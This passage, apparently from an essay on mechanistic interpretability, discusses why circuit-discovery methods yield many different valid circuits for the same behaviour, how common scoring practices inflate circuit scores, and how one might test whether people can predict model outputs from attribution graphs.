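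These results all come from toy networks. Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why. As a small step up, they trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Which differences between circuits matter

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for real language models, using a simple copying task. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to produce D. Only one thing varied between versions of the task, which was how common the tokens were in the models' training text. An automatic method extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

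The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections but worked about as well on each other's tokens. Someone who compared only the diagrams would have concluded that the models copy rare tokens in a different way. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections that most of the circuits shared was enough for at least 99% of their performance. Even repeated runs with equally common tokens gave different circuits.

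Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to how the method works. It tests connections one at a time and removes each one the model can do without. When two connections can do the same job, the method can remove either, and slight differences in the input determine which one remains. They compare this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures can perform the same function. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

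They also found that many researchers score a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in it, including connections that the circuit leaves out. This can raise the score by as much as 85 percentage points, so a circuit diagram may owe its good score to connections it doesn't show.

Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the connections in the circuit, extracting the circuit several times, and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This would leave fewer accidental arrows. It could also remove a real backup route if the method keeps one route in half the runs and its substitute in the other half. Their study doesn't cover differences between individual features or positions in the text, so it offers little evidence about attribution graphs.

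Other researchers have looked for the source of the instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) tests GPT-2 small on the name task and a number-comparison task. It reports that the importance of a connection varies from one input to another even when researchers calculate it exactly, so better approximations alone can't eliminate the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that gives more consistent circuits across new samples of similar prompts, but rewording the prompts still often produces a substantially different circuit. A diagram's caption should therefore name the wordings tested as well as the task.

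### Can people predict anything from these diagrams?

Hegarty tested whether people could work out from a drawing how a pulley would turn. Circuit diagrams need a similar test, because a drawing can match a network well and still not help its readers. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Lindsey and colleagues report asking outsiders to predict from the diagrams what the model would do.

Lindsey and colleagues report from their own experience that, when the method works, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in an hour or two. They also say that many of the mechanisms surprised them, which suggests that they learned something from the graphs. But they did not register their guesses in advance or make a blind comparison.

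A fair experiment would compare people who have seen the graph with a control group who have seen only the prompt and the model's reply. It would also have to use cases where general knowledge doesn't help, because anyone who knows that Sacramento is the capital of California could guess the result of the swap without seeing the graph. Researchers could, for instance, ask participants to predict the model's output when "Dallas" is suppressed but "Texas" is left alone.
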